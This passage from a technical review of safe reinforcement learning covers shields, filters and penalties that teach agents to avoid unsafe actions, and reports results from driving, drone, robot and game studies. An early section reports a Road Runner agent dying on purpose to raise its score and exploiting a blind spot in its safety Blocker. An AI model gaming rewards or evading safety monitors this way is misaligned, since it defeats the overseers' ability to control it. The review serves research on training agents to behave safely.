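The frozen agent's count of zero is evidence that a blocked learner can learn to avoid the blocked actions itself, at least when it is penalised for attempting them. But this is about the easiest possible case, because the rule concerns one strip of the screen and the agent can obey it by moving up at the last moment. The researchers also left the Blocker on while they counted, so the agent never faced the consequences of a mistake.

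#### An accidental test in Road Runner

Road Runner provided an unplanned test without the shield. If the character dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. Agents learn to die on purpose to raise their score. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for most of 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and let the Coyote catch it.

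The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Millions of frames of blocking and penalties had discouraged certain kinds of death without teaching the agent to avoid dying, so it switched to a kind that carried no penalty. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Replacing the human overseer with a trained Blocker is also harder than the Pong result suggests. Training the Pong Blocker took about 120 examples of catastrophic moves. A new agent attempted one every 166 observations, and a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided the forbidden zone would attempt one about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

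### Agents that stayed safe without the shield

Other researchers have designed training so that the agent gains nothing by relying on protection. In Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, a backup policy takes over when the agent proposes an action that is too dangerous, and steers the agent to safety. The training record omits the rescue and ends the episode there with a penalty of −1, as if the agent had had a fatal accident.

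The agent can't learn to count on a rescue that it never sees. If it comes close to the best possible score in this altered version of the task, Wagener and colleagues prove that it will also be nearly as safe as the backup policy when it runs alone:

risk(learned policy) ≤ risk(backup policy) + ε

Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score, and risk is the chance of a violation, with early violations weighted more heavily. If the backup policy's risk is 1% and ε is 0.02, the agent's risk is at most 3%. The proof requires a backup policy that is safe from the starting state and an intervention rule that meets certain conditions. It does not show that training will make ε small, which is hard to know for a neural network. However, Wagener and colleagues report that their agents ran safely without intervention in simulated robotics tasks.

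The clearest recent case comes from simulated traffic. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) started with ten driving policies that drove fast and collided often. They trained each one further on a roundabout and on an intersection, with a filter that prevented collisions and a penalty whenever the filter changed an action. Every 20 rounds of training, they ran the policies without the filter for eight simulated minutes.

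Over the 20 training runs, collisions in these unfiltered tests fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, while further training without a filter and with the original reward only reduced them to 0.59. The number of cars reaching their destinations rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so they had not become safe by standing still. When the filter was switched back on, it changed 6% of the trained policies' actions, down from 14%.

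This looks like the opposite of the Snake result, but the driving policies had already crashed many times in a first stage of training without the filter, which was added only for the second stage. Xu and colleagues also never trained with the filter alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. They keep the filter on when the cars are in use, because 0.04 collisions per kilometre is still one every 25 kilometres.

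### Comparing agents when the task decides the count

An unshielded learner is a demanding standard for comparison only if it can learn from its mistakes. It was one in Snake, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports two tasks in which it was not. In one, the agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. Without a shield, it learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other, an opponent chased the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to get away, and it was caught more and more often as training went on.

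An agent may also lack the information it needs to avoid harm without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues first tried their shield on a simpler snake that observed only the distance to the next apple. With the shield on, it won 96 games out of 100. It could never have learned to avoid the other snake, because it couldn't observe the other snake's position. If it had crashed in an unshielded test, the cause would have been this missing information, and training without a shield would not have fixed the problem.

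Raw violation counts can't be compared directly between experiments for similar reasons. The Snake researchers count games, Xu and colleagues count kilometres, and a longer game or a busier road gives any policy more chances to fail. It is more useful to compare policies that face the same task for the same length of time. Even then, the number of training runs matters as much as the number of test games. Huang and Ontañón averaged four runs per setting, which is enough to show a fall from 40 to 17 but not a small effect.

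Freezing the policy when the shield is switched off shows what the agent had learned by then, but not what would happen if it kept learning. The agent might learn from its first few violations and soon need no shield, or it might forget, as the Pong agent did. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was off, so their results show what happens when learning continues and don't belong with the frozen tests.

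Most of these tests also took place where the agent had trained. The snakes played on a familiar map, and the strategy agents kept the same map size. Xu and colleagues show how much safer a policy can look on its training map than on a new one. Before adding any filter, they trained some driving policies with a reward that penalised dangerous actions well before a collision. Although these policies had learned from their own crashes, their collision rate rose from 0.05 per kilometre on the training map to 0.59 on a map they had never seen.

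## Penalising the actions that a shield blocks

The traffic study by Xu and colleagues did not establish how much of the cars' improvement came from the penalty for triggering the filter. Yang and colleagues tested the filter and the penalty separately in their walled square. When they added a penalty to the filter, the policy's success rate without the filter rose from 38.7% to 92.7%.

### How the penalty works

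When a filter cuts several unsafe proposals to the same speed, they all earn the same reward. A penalty for each correction separates them again without making training any less safe. Markgraf and colleagues give a common form, in which w is a weight that the designers choose:

penalty = w × ‖v_proposed − v_executed‖²

If the filter cuts proposals of 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second to 1, a weight of 1 gives penalties of 0.25, 4 and 81 points. Lowering a proposal from 3 to 2.9 reduces the penalty by 0.39 points, which gives training a gradient towards the safe speed. A fixed penalty for every blocked action would distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones, but it would penalise 1.5 and 10 equally. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents with proportional penalties have often done better than agents with fixed penalties or none.

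Designers can subtract the penalty from the reward or add it directly to the error that training minimises for each action. Subtracting it from the reward makes it part of the long-term total that the agent maximises, so it also discourages moves that lead to later corrections, such as entering a gap where the filter will have to correct the agent. A penalty added to the error doesn't account for later corrections, and it can move a proposed action only as far as the edge of the safe set. A policy that proposes actions exactly on the edge has no safety margin once the filter is off.

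### Speed limits from a barrier function

CBF-RL is named after the control barrier function (CBF), which measures how far the agent is from a violation. The function h is positive where the agent is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. In the simulated square, the agent and the obstacles are discs, and h is the agent's smallest clearance to any obstacle or wall. The clearance between two discs is the distance between their centres minus both radii.

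Safety requires only that h never falls below zero. The filter's constraint, ∇h · v ≥ −αh, is stricter because it limits how fast h may fall. If α is 2 per second, an agent that always approached as fast as the rule permits would lose 2% of its remaining clearance every hundredth of a second. Starting from half a metre, it would have 6.6 centimetres left after one second, and its clearance would never reach zero.

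This reasoning assumes continuous motion, whereas a simulator moves in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the clearance after k steps of length Δt satisfies

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − error

where the error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. With short steps they can therefore use the continuous rule, which has a simple exact solution. Because h is a distance, ∇h has length 1, and the corrected velocity is

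v_safe = v + max(0, −αh − ∇h · v) ∇h

Suppose an obstacle lies half a metre to the east and α is 2. The direction away from it is ∇h = (−1, 0). The agent proposes moving at 1.5 metres per second east and 0.4 north, or v = (1.5, 0.4). Then ∇h · v is −1.5, but the rule requires at least −1, so the value is 0.5 too low. The filter adds 0.5 × (−1, 0) to v, so the agent moves at (1.0, 0.4).

The penalty for the same proposal has two parts:

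r_CBF = min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + [exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1]

The first part is minus the amount by which the proposal exceeds the speed limit, here −0.5. The second depends on the size of the correction. With σ set to 0.5, as in the experiment, it is e⁻¹ − 1, or −0.63, for a total of −1.13. The second part changes quickly when the excess is small but never falls below −1, so it adds a strong signal near the limit without producing very large penalties. The first part keeps growing in size with the excess, so the penalty still has a slope when a proposal is far too fast.

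Yang and colleagues multiply the total by 100, which makes the penalty −113 for this one step. A collision subtracts 1 point, and heading straight for the goal at top speed adds 20 points a step. The penalty therefore outweighs everything else in the reward whenever a proposal is well over the limit.

### Filter, penalty, both or neither

The researchers trained four policies: one with both the filter and the penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. In penalty-only training, the software calculated what the filter would have done and deducted the penalty, but didn't block the agent's moves. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 random layouts.

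| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter looked the same when tested with it on, but with it off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the one trained with no protection. The gap of 12.7 percentage points is too large to be explained by the choice of test layouts, but with only one success rate per policy, we can't tell how much a second training run would have differed.

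The rewards may explain this. The filter-only agent never hit anything in training, so it never lost the point for a collision, and nearly all its reward came from progress towards the goal. Heading straight for the goal worked well because the filter removes only the motion towards an obstacle, and the remaining sideways motion can carry the agent around it. Without the filter, the same policy drives into the obstacle. The unprotected agent had at least lost some reward for collisions in training.

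The penalty produced nearly all of the internalised avoidance. Adding it to the filter raised unfiltered success by 54 points, while adding the filter to the penalty raised it by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy slightly more robust to disturbances. With random noise added to the agent's velocity, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of layouts without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only policy.

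The 51.4% is a weak benchmark for learning from collisions, because the unprotected agent lost only one point for each collision. It might have learned much more from a heavier penalty. Agents in Snake did learn more from real crashes than from an informed shield's penalties. The barrier penalty is probably easier to learn from than those penalties, though, because it depends on the agent's current position and velocity and grows with the size of the mistake.

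Even the best policy did not fully replace its filter, failing in 73 of 1,000 layouts without the filter and in 10 with it. The filter had kept some states out of the training data, but that can't be the main reason for the failures without it, because the penalty-only agent trained without a filter and failed slightly more often. CBF-RL has also given weaker results with several robots.

### A humanoid without a filter

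Yang and colleagues also used CBF-RL to train policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation. They then ran the policies on the real robot with no filter.

For the first task, the robot was modelled as a disc moving across the floor. It located obstacles with a depth camera and approximated them as cylinders. Even when its velocity commands would have taken it into an obstacle, the robot changed speed and direction and went around.

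The second task was climbing stairs, where the usual accident is a toe hitting the front of the next step. Here h is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to that surface. The robot climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre steps, several outdoor staircases, and steps 30 centimetres high. A policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet on the 30-centimetre steps and stumbled.

The climbing policy had no access to the simulator's data on where each step was. It used only measurements of the robot's own joints and motion to determine when to climb and how high to lift the robot's feet. A penalty can therefore teach avoidance to a policy that observes less than the shield does, as long as the policy has other clues to the danger.

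These tests are demonstrations more than measurements, because the researchers give no failure rates for the robot and did not repeat the comparison of filter and penalty on the robot. For the stairs, they also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised the force on the swinging foot, so the barrier penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

### Ending the episode at each intervention

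The theorem behind CBF-RL applies to motion that obeys the speed limit, so it does not guarantee that a policy will be safe once the filter is off. Wagener and colleagues do offer such a guarantee. Their penalty is harsher, because each intervention ends the episode and the agent loses a point as well as everything it could have earned afterwards.

Their intervener compares two risks. One is the risk of a violation if the agent takes its proposed action and the backup policy acts from then on. The other is the risk if the backup policy acts immediately. The intervener steps in when the first exceeds the second by more than a tolerance η. When η and the estimation error σ are small, the full guarantee for the learned policy running alone includes a term for them:

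risk(learned policy) ≤ estimated risk(backup policy) + (η + σ) / (1 − γ) + ε

Here σ is the maximum amount by which the risk estimates may be too optimistic in a single step, and ε is again the agent's shortfall from the best possible score. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives each later step less weight. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of one in a thousand per step adds up to ten percentage points of risk, so the intervener has to be strict for the guarantee to be useful.

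The proof rests on these assumptions:

- A violation is final. The agent cannot return to safety and earns nothing more.
- The risk estimates are never too optimistic by more than σ.
- Wherever the intervener blocks some actions, it permits at least one other.
- Training gets within ε of the best possible score.

The bound is also useful only if the backup policy is safe from the starting state, though it needn't be safe everywhere.

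The third assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a move earns one point and leads to a state where the intervener blocks every action. With a penalty of 1 and γ at 0.99, the move is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, slightly more than a safe alternative that earns nothing. The best policy in training therefore makes the move, and without the intervener it then commits a violation.

A penalty of 2 would fix this example. But if the agent collects its point 100 steps before the intervention, discounting reduces the penalty to 0.73, which is less than the point it gained. Wagener and colleagues show that no fixed penalty is large enough for every task of this kind, and they warn that very large penalties make learning erratic. Their rule avoids the problem because it never blocks the action with the lowest estimated risk.

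In one experiment, the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple intervener predicted the height after each proposed action and stepped in if it was too close to the limit. The runner committed no violations while training with this intervener but was consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think the intervener stepped in too late, in states where every available action was already unacceptable. Runners trained with another intervener, which planned several steps ahead, were consistently safe without it.

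Both groups of runners lost reward each time the shield intervened. The penalty worked only when the shield intervened early enough for the runner to have a better option.

### Learning to drive beside an expert

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) pair the learner with a guardian, an already trained policy that can take over the driving like an instructor with dual controls. It does so when the learner proposes an action that the guardian would have been very unlikely to choose. The learner also trains on recordings of what the guardian did.

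The designers set a target number of takeovers per episode instead of a fixed penalty for each takeover. The software raises the penalty when the learner exceeds the target and lowers it when the learner is below it.

The researchers trained each learner on 100 simulated road layouts and tested it, without the guardian, on 50 others. The safety cost in the table rises by one point for each collision.

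| Driver | Drives that reached the destination | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| Learner with guardian and takeover penalty | 85% | 0.56 |
| Learner with guardian, no takeover penalty | 0% | 1.00 |
| Learner without guardian, penalised for collisions | 68% | 8.68 |

On roads it had never seen, the learner trained with the full method succeeded nearly as often as the guardian, with less than half the guardian's safety cost. Its safety cost was still 0.56, or roughly one collision every two drives.

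Without the takeover penalty, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road. This had worked in training because the guardian took over and its driving earned the reward. In the test nobody took over, and the learner left the road every time. It had still trained on the guardian's recorded actions, so examples of good driving were not enough to prevent dependence on the guardian. The penalty also mattered more than the driving reward. When Peng and colleagues removed the driving reward but kept the penalty and the recordings, the learner reached its destination in 79% of drives, with a safety cost of 0.43.

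### How large should the penalty be?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested four weights on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. The figure extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the drone could not follow it perfectly without a violation. The score, out of 250, measures how closely the drone kept to its moving target and does not count violations.

| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
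|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A designer who tuned the weight with the filter on would choose 1 because it gives the best score in the first column, but the resulting drone can hardly fly its course without the filter. This dependence largely disappears somewhere between weights of 1 and 10, while the filtered score falls by less than 2%. Unfiltered scores at a weight of 10 varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 50 points, compared with 19 at a weight of 100.

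Drones that scored well without the filter were not necessarily safe. At every penalty weight, the trained drones broke the limits once the filter was off, though heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even when training penalises corrections.

No single penalty weight suits every task. Markgraf and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 2 on four tasks. The same weights worked well in two of them, but in a pendulum-balancing task the larger weights could reduce performance sharply. Peng and colleagues' adjustable penalty replaces the weight with a target for takeovers, which is easier to interpret. The adjustment needs care, though, because a simpler method made training unstable and cut the success rate from 85% to 67%.

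Designers can also alternate between the two goals instead of adding them together. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a network to copy demonstrations of car racing. Their method alternates between one training step that improves the copying and several steps that move the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. With no filter at run time, the network broke the limits in 1% of episodes, compared with 15% for plain copying. An ordinary weighted penalty, at its best setting, led to violations in about six times as many episodes as the alternating method. The method matched the lap times of plain copying but needed extra computation during training. Because the network learned by imitation, it is uncertain how well the method would work for an agent learning by trial and error.

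### Too much caution

Penalising an agent for every action that the shield blocks includes penalising it for actions that would have done no harm. The barrier rule blocks a speed of 1.5 metres per second at half a metre from a wall, even if the robot's brakes are good enough to stop it in time. While the filter is on, a strict limit only slows the robot down. Once the policy has learned the limit, the robot will keep to it even after the designers remove the filter.

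The guarantee of Wagener and colleagues comes with a bound on this loss. Compared with the best policy, the learned one may give up as much as

2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where P is the chance, with early steps weighted more heavily, that the best policy would have triggered the intervener. If γ is 0.99 and P is 1%, the first term is 2 points out of a possible 100. If the best policy would trigger the intervener half the time, the bound promises nothing.

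The effect of caution on performance depends on where the best actions lie. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties improved performance in a balancing task, where the safest position is also the target. In their navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the reward of agents with random policies. Peng and colleagues found that making the guardian stricter also lowered performance beyond a certain point, because the learner had less freedom to explore.

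Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving the humanoid's task policy only the task reward, but the filter then has to stay on.

### When the shield is wrong

The penalty teaches the agent to avoid what the shield blocks, which is not always what does harm. When Peng and colleagues replaced the guardian's judgement with a rule to intervene when the car got too close to another vehicle or the road's edge, the agent's success rate without the shield fell from 85% to 57%. They suggest that no one can write rules for every dangerous situation. Guardians that drove poorly also produced worse learners, perhaps because their interventions were too erratic to learn from.

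CBF-RL needs the position and size of every obstacle to calculate h and its direction. A simulator can supply these exactly, which is one reason the method suits robots that train in simulation and work outside it. For harms that nobody can measure as a distance, designers would first have to find another quantity to put in the formula.

If a shield misses a danger, the violation happens during training, and the agent can still learn from it provided the reward counts violations. The Road Runner agent exploited the gap in its Blocker because its reward did not count violations properly. If the shield blocks a harmless action every time, the agent never finds out that the action was harmless. It receives the penalty, stops proposing the action, and will probably keep avoiding it after the shield is removed.

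## Withdrawing the shield gradually, or copying it into the learner

Designers can weaken the shield in small steps, so that the agent learns what blocked actions would have done while it still has some protection. Terrace's pigeons made almost no mistakes while he gradually introduced the signal they had to ignore. Gradually removing a shield is riskier because the agent has to make at least a few mistakes to learn from them, and Carr and colleagues measured how many.

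### Fading in six grid worlds

Their agents moved around six small grid worlds and could observe only part of each one. In one world, a rover with noisy readings of its position and fuel had to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. In others, the agent had to get past patrolling robots, find its way through a maze of traps, or catch a robot before it escaped.

The shield kept a list of every state the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far. It allowed an action only if the agent could still avoid a violation and reach its goal afterward, whichever of those states it was in. To build the shield, the researchers needed to know which moves were possible, but not how likely each one was.

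They trained agents for 5,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, in four ways. Some agents never had a shield and some always had one. For the rest, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. It was then either removed at once or acted with a probability that fell gradually to zero. Whenever the shield did not act, the agent could take a forbidden action and be penalized for it. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the table gives the average number of violations over the six worlds.

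| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always shielded | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly removed, the agents broke the rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues describe such an agent as "overly reliant on the effect of the shield". It retains some good decisions but still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. Their shield masks forbidden actions, so training had never directly lowered the scores of those actions.

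These agents still did better than agents that had never had a shield. Rewards were rare in these worlds, and unprotected agents often failed before finding one. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 with one. The shield let agents succeed early, and they kept some of what they learned.

Sudden removal led to about 70 times as many violations during learning as gradual removal. For example, an agent inclined to choose a forbidden action on one in ten visits to a dangerous spot would break the rule that often with no shield, but on only one visit in 200 if the shield still acted 95% of the time. In three of the six worlds, a violation carried a 1,000-point penalty, so even a few could make the agent much less likely to choose the action before the shield weakened further.

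These agents kept learning after the shield began to fade, so they learned partly from their own violations. They made a few penalised errors, where full shielding would have allowed none. That is acceptable if a violation only loses a game, but not if it kills a pedestrian.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". But agents still committed violations after learning, an average of five with gradual removal and 502 with sudden removal. Later in the paper, Carr and colleagues acknowledge that gradual removal "cannot prevent safety violations completely".

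The averages also hide differences between the worlds. If every one of the 4,000 episodes after a sudden removal ended in a violation in one world, that world alone would add 667 to the average, so sudden removal may have failed almost every time in three worlds and seldom in the others. How quickly the shield fades matters too, because an agent that keeps most of its shield for most of the 4,000 episodes has few chances to make mistakes.

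### Why partial protection teaches more

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, faded a filter in a different way. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 metres square with one obstacle. It earned 10 points for arriving and lost 10 for a collision, which did not end the episode. Near the obstacle, the robot executed a blend of two actions:

executed action = β × filter's action + (1 − β) × proposed action

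The weight β fell steadily from 1 to 0 over five million training steps.

Blending restores information that an ordinary filter removes. Where the filter cuts approach speeds of 1.5 and 3 metres per second to 1, a blend with β at 0.7 would give 1.15 and 1.6. The worse proposal now has a worse result, so the learner can tell the two apart. But both speeds are above the limit, so the blend no longer guarantees safety. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend actions for a similar reason. Their weight, however, depends on how close the danger is, and the safe controller stays in the system permanently.

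Guerrier and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. Agents trained with a constant filter learned to reach the goal but drove through the obstacle once the researchers switched the filter off. These agents estimated high future rewards even for positions inside the obstacle, as long as they were facing the goal.

The agents with a fading filter eventually earned close to the maximum reward without it. They first learned the way to the goal under the filter's protection, then learned about the obstacle as that protection weakened. After a million steps, their reward estimates closely resembled those of the constant-filter agents and showed no sign of the obstacle. By five million steps, their estimates inside the obstacle were negative.

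A third group received only a penalty for departing from the filter's advice, with no override. These agents learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle, whereas Yang and colleagues' penalty-only policies succeeded in 91.9% of layouts. A difference in rewards may explain this. Yang and colleagues also rewarded progress towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues rewarded only arrival. In Guerrier and colleagues' arena, an unprotected agent could be penalised repeatedly inside the obstacle without ever learning that reaching the goal earned a reward. The override may have helped mainly by getting agents to the goal often enough to learn this.

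*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) also loosens the protection during training but never removes it. A recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated legged robot leaves a safe region, and the region grows as training goes on. Across three robots, the method had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than a standard learning algorithm. That comparison doesn't show how much the growing region contributed, because the standard algorithm had no recovery controller either. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the controller stays on after training, so the results don't show how safely the robots would walk without it.

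### A teacher that learns when to withdraw help

A fixed schedule weakens the shield whether or not the agent is ready. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) compares its alternative to how parents teach a child to ride a bicycle. They start with training wheels, later run behind the bicycle, and move to the next stage when the child rides well enough.

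In their system, one program acts as the teacher and the learning agents are its students. The teacher has a fixed set of interventions, each of which returns a student to safety when the student enters a danger zone. It switches from one intervention to the next when the student's average reward is high enough and the student needs rescuing rarely enough. The teacher finds good thresholds by trying them on one student after another and comparing how well the students perform without help at the end.

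Each student has an allowance of rescues, and the software penalises it for exceeding the allowance. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps within its training limits is also safe enough alone if

rescues allowed + violations allowed in training ≤ violations allowed without the teacher

This is because a student without a teacher can fail only by entering a state where the teacher used to rescue it, or by reaching a violation that the teacher could not have prevented. Suppose the task tolerates one violation in 100 episodes and the teacher could have prevented every violation. The student must then need no more than one rescue in 100 episodes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular student will learn to do this.

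In the first experiment, students had to cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into the water. A gentle intervention moved a student back one step. Students trained only this way found the goal but then stopped improving, because they had learned to recover from mistakes in a way the real task did not allow. A harsher intervention sent the student back to the start, and students trained only with it did not explore enough to reach the goal. The best curriculum, which the teacher found after working with 30 students, began with the gentle intervention and switched to the harsh one.

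The second experiment was a simulated moon landing. The two interventions differed in how much space they left the student to fly in before rescuing it. The table shows how students with each kind of training performed on average when tested without interventions.

| Training | Failures during training | Failure rate in tests | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow space only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
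| Wide space only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |
| No intervention | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |

Students confined to the narrow space had the fewest failures in training but did worst on the test. They had never experienced large parts of the space they might later fly through. Students that moved from the narrow space to the wide one did almost as well on the test as unprotected students, and had about one training failure for every 770 among the unprotected students.

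Protection may not have caused the remaining gap of 2.6 percentage points. When Turchetta and colleagues used the same curriculum on students with noisy sensors, these students failed slightly less often than unprotected ones (10.5% compared with 11.8%). Students with a simpler network failed slightly more often (6.6% compared with 6.1%).

### Why copying safe actions can fail

Gradually withdrawing the filter usually means the agent discovers some dangers by running into them. The agent could instead learn by copying the filter, which can calculate a safe action for any state its model covers.

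Cao and Borrelli conclude from tests with a simulated racing car that "safe labels alone do not give a safe policy", where the labels are the expert actions that a network learns to copy. Their expert driver broke the track limits in 26% of test episodes, and a filter prevented all of these violations. A network that copied the unfiltered expert broke the limits in 15.3% of episodes when it drove alone. A network that copied the filtered expert still did so in 6.7%, although every action it had copied was safe.

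Their method of alternating between copying and safety corrections reduced the figure to 1.0%, mainly because it changed which states entered the training data. During training, the network did part of the driving, and the expert supplied the right action for the states the network reached. The researchers later trained new networks by plain copying on data from earlier runs. The new networks broke the limits in 3.6% of episodes when the data came from a run that had used safety corrections, compared with 31% when it came from a run of plain copying.

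The network must therefore train on the states where it will need the right answer. If it collects those states by driving, it may crash, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### Asking about collisions that never happen

Gadipudi and colleagues get these states without letting the learner drive into them. They invent near-collisions, ask the filter what it would do, and train the policy on the answers. For a team of robots, the method works like this:

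1. The robots practise behind a filter that observes all of them and corrects their actions. The software stores the executed actions and their results.
2. At each update, the software assembles 256 states to ask about. It invents 40% of them by taking the obstacles and goals from a stored state and placing robots within 60 centimetres of an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it. Another 30% are stored states, and the last 30% are stored states with the positions and speeds shifted at random.
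3. In each state, a simple controller proposes an action that heads for the goal, and the filter corrects it. The corrected action is the label.
4. Training adjusts the policy so that its own action in that state moves closer to the label. The software only calculates these actions and never carries them out, so asking the questions can't cause a collision.
5. After training, each robot runs the policy without the filter, using only what it can sense nearby.

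Copying can at best reproduce the simple controller with its corrections. The policy therefore also uses implicit Q-learning to learn from the rewards that followed executed actions, so that it can find better routes.

In one set of runs, the researchers periodically tested the partly trained policy without its filter. At first it collided in almost every episode, even though the robots using the filter had never collided. The collision rate in these tests fell to about 5% as the policy's outputs came closer to the filter's.

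### From copying errors to collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a link between the copying error and the risk of a collision. The proof applies to robots that set their own velocity directly.

It begins with the filter's speed limit, which the label obeys. If a policy's action differs from the label by 0.1 metres per second, the policy can exceed the limit for approaching a wall or obstacle by at most that much. For two robots approaching each other, the maximum excess is about 1.4 times the difference.

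Next, the proof follows what an excess does to the robot's clearance. Let h be the clearance beyond a safety margin of width ρ, so that a collision requires h to fall below −ρ. If ν is the excess speed and Δt the length of a step, then

h_next ≥ (1 − αΔt) h − Δt ν

Each excess uses up some clearance, but the factor 1 − αΔt shrinks the effect of earlier excesses at every step.

The last part turns this into a probability. For any one obstacle and any one step,

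chance of a collision ≤ C × average of ν² / (αρ)²

The average is over the states the software asked about, but any collisions will happen in the states the robots reach in use. The bound therefore assumes that no kind of situation comes up more than C times as often in use as it did among the questions. If the robots meet a kind of situation that none of the questions covered, no value of C is large enough and the bound fails.

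Even when the assumption holds, the bound is loose. In the experiments, α was 3 per second and the margin around obstacles was 7.5 centimetres. With C at 1 and a typical excess of 0.05 metres per second, the chance of hitting a given obstacle is at most 4.9% per step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, over which these bounds add up to far more than 100%, yet one set of policies with a typical excess of about this size collided in only 0.7% of episodes. The theorem shows which error training should reduce, but not that the remaining risk is small.

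The researchers checked the inequalities on 75 trained policies and found no exceptions. Among the 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, those with smaller copying errors generally had fewer collisions. Coverage got worse when the researchers moved one set of policies from scenes with five robots to scenes with sixteen. The typical difference between the policy's action and the filter's output rose from 0.4 to 1.7 metres per second, and the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.7% to 16.3%.

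The bound is harder to apply to robots with momentum, which control their acceleration and can't change speed instantly. For these robots, it has an extra term that could use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests instead.

### Testing the copied filter

The main tests used robots with momentum. The researchers trained policies with three robots and four obstacles, then ran them without a filter in the same kind of scene and in a scene with sixteen robots and two obstacles. Each figure averages three training runs, with 100 test episodes for each.

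| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Copying alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Soft actor-critic with copying | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
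| Implicit Q-learning with copying | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Copying the shield eliminated collisions in the familiar scene with every learning algorithm tested. Even soft actor-critic, which suffers from action aliasing, went from almost constant collisions to none. This is the clearest evidence that a learner can learn to avoid violations without committing any, if someone can show it dangerous states and a teacher can label them correctly.

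A policy that has no collisions in 300 episodes could still have a true collision rate of up to about 1%. The crowded scene is also more informative than the familiar one. Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight given to copying in training, and the three-robot policies never collided at any weight they tried. With sixteen robots, the same policies' collision rates ranged from 1.3% of episodes at the heaviest weight to 36% at the lightest. A designer who tested only with three robots might well have chosen the lightest weight, because it got 97.9% of the robots to their goals, compared with 93.3% at the heaviest.

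Copying the filter made the robots somewhat less likely to reach their goals in the familiar scene. They sometimes waited instead of entering a narrow gap, and the filter itself got only about 95% of robots to their goals in that scene. Policies that could observe the whole arena entered such gaps more readily and collided in 8.3% of episodes. They also used a different type of network, so the extra information may not explain the difference.

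The two conditions for copying are easy to meet for discs moving around an arena. Software can place a disc anywhere, and a filter can calculate a safe action from positions and speeds. But some of the invented states had no safe action, because the disc was moving too fast for any permitted acceleration to prevent a violation. Copying is much less useful in tasks where nobody can describe the dangerous states in advance, or where the teacher is unreliable in unfamiliar states.

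### Copying compared with penalties

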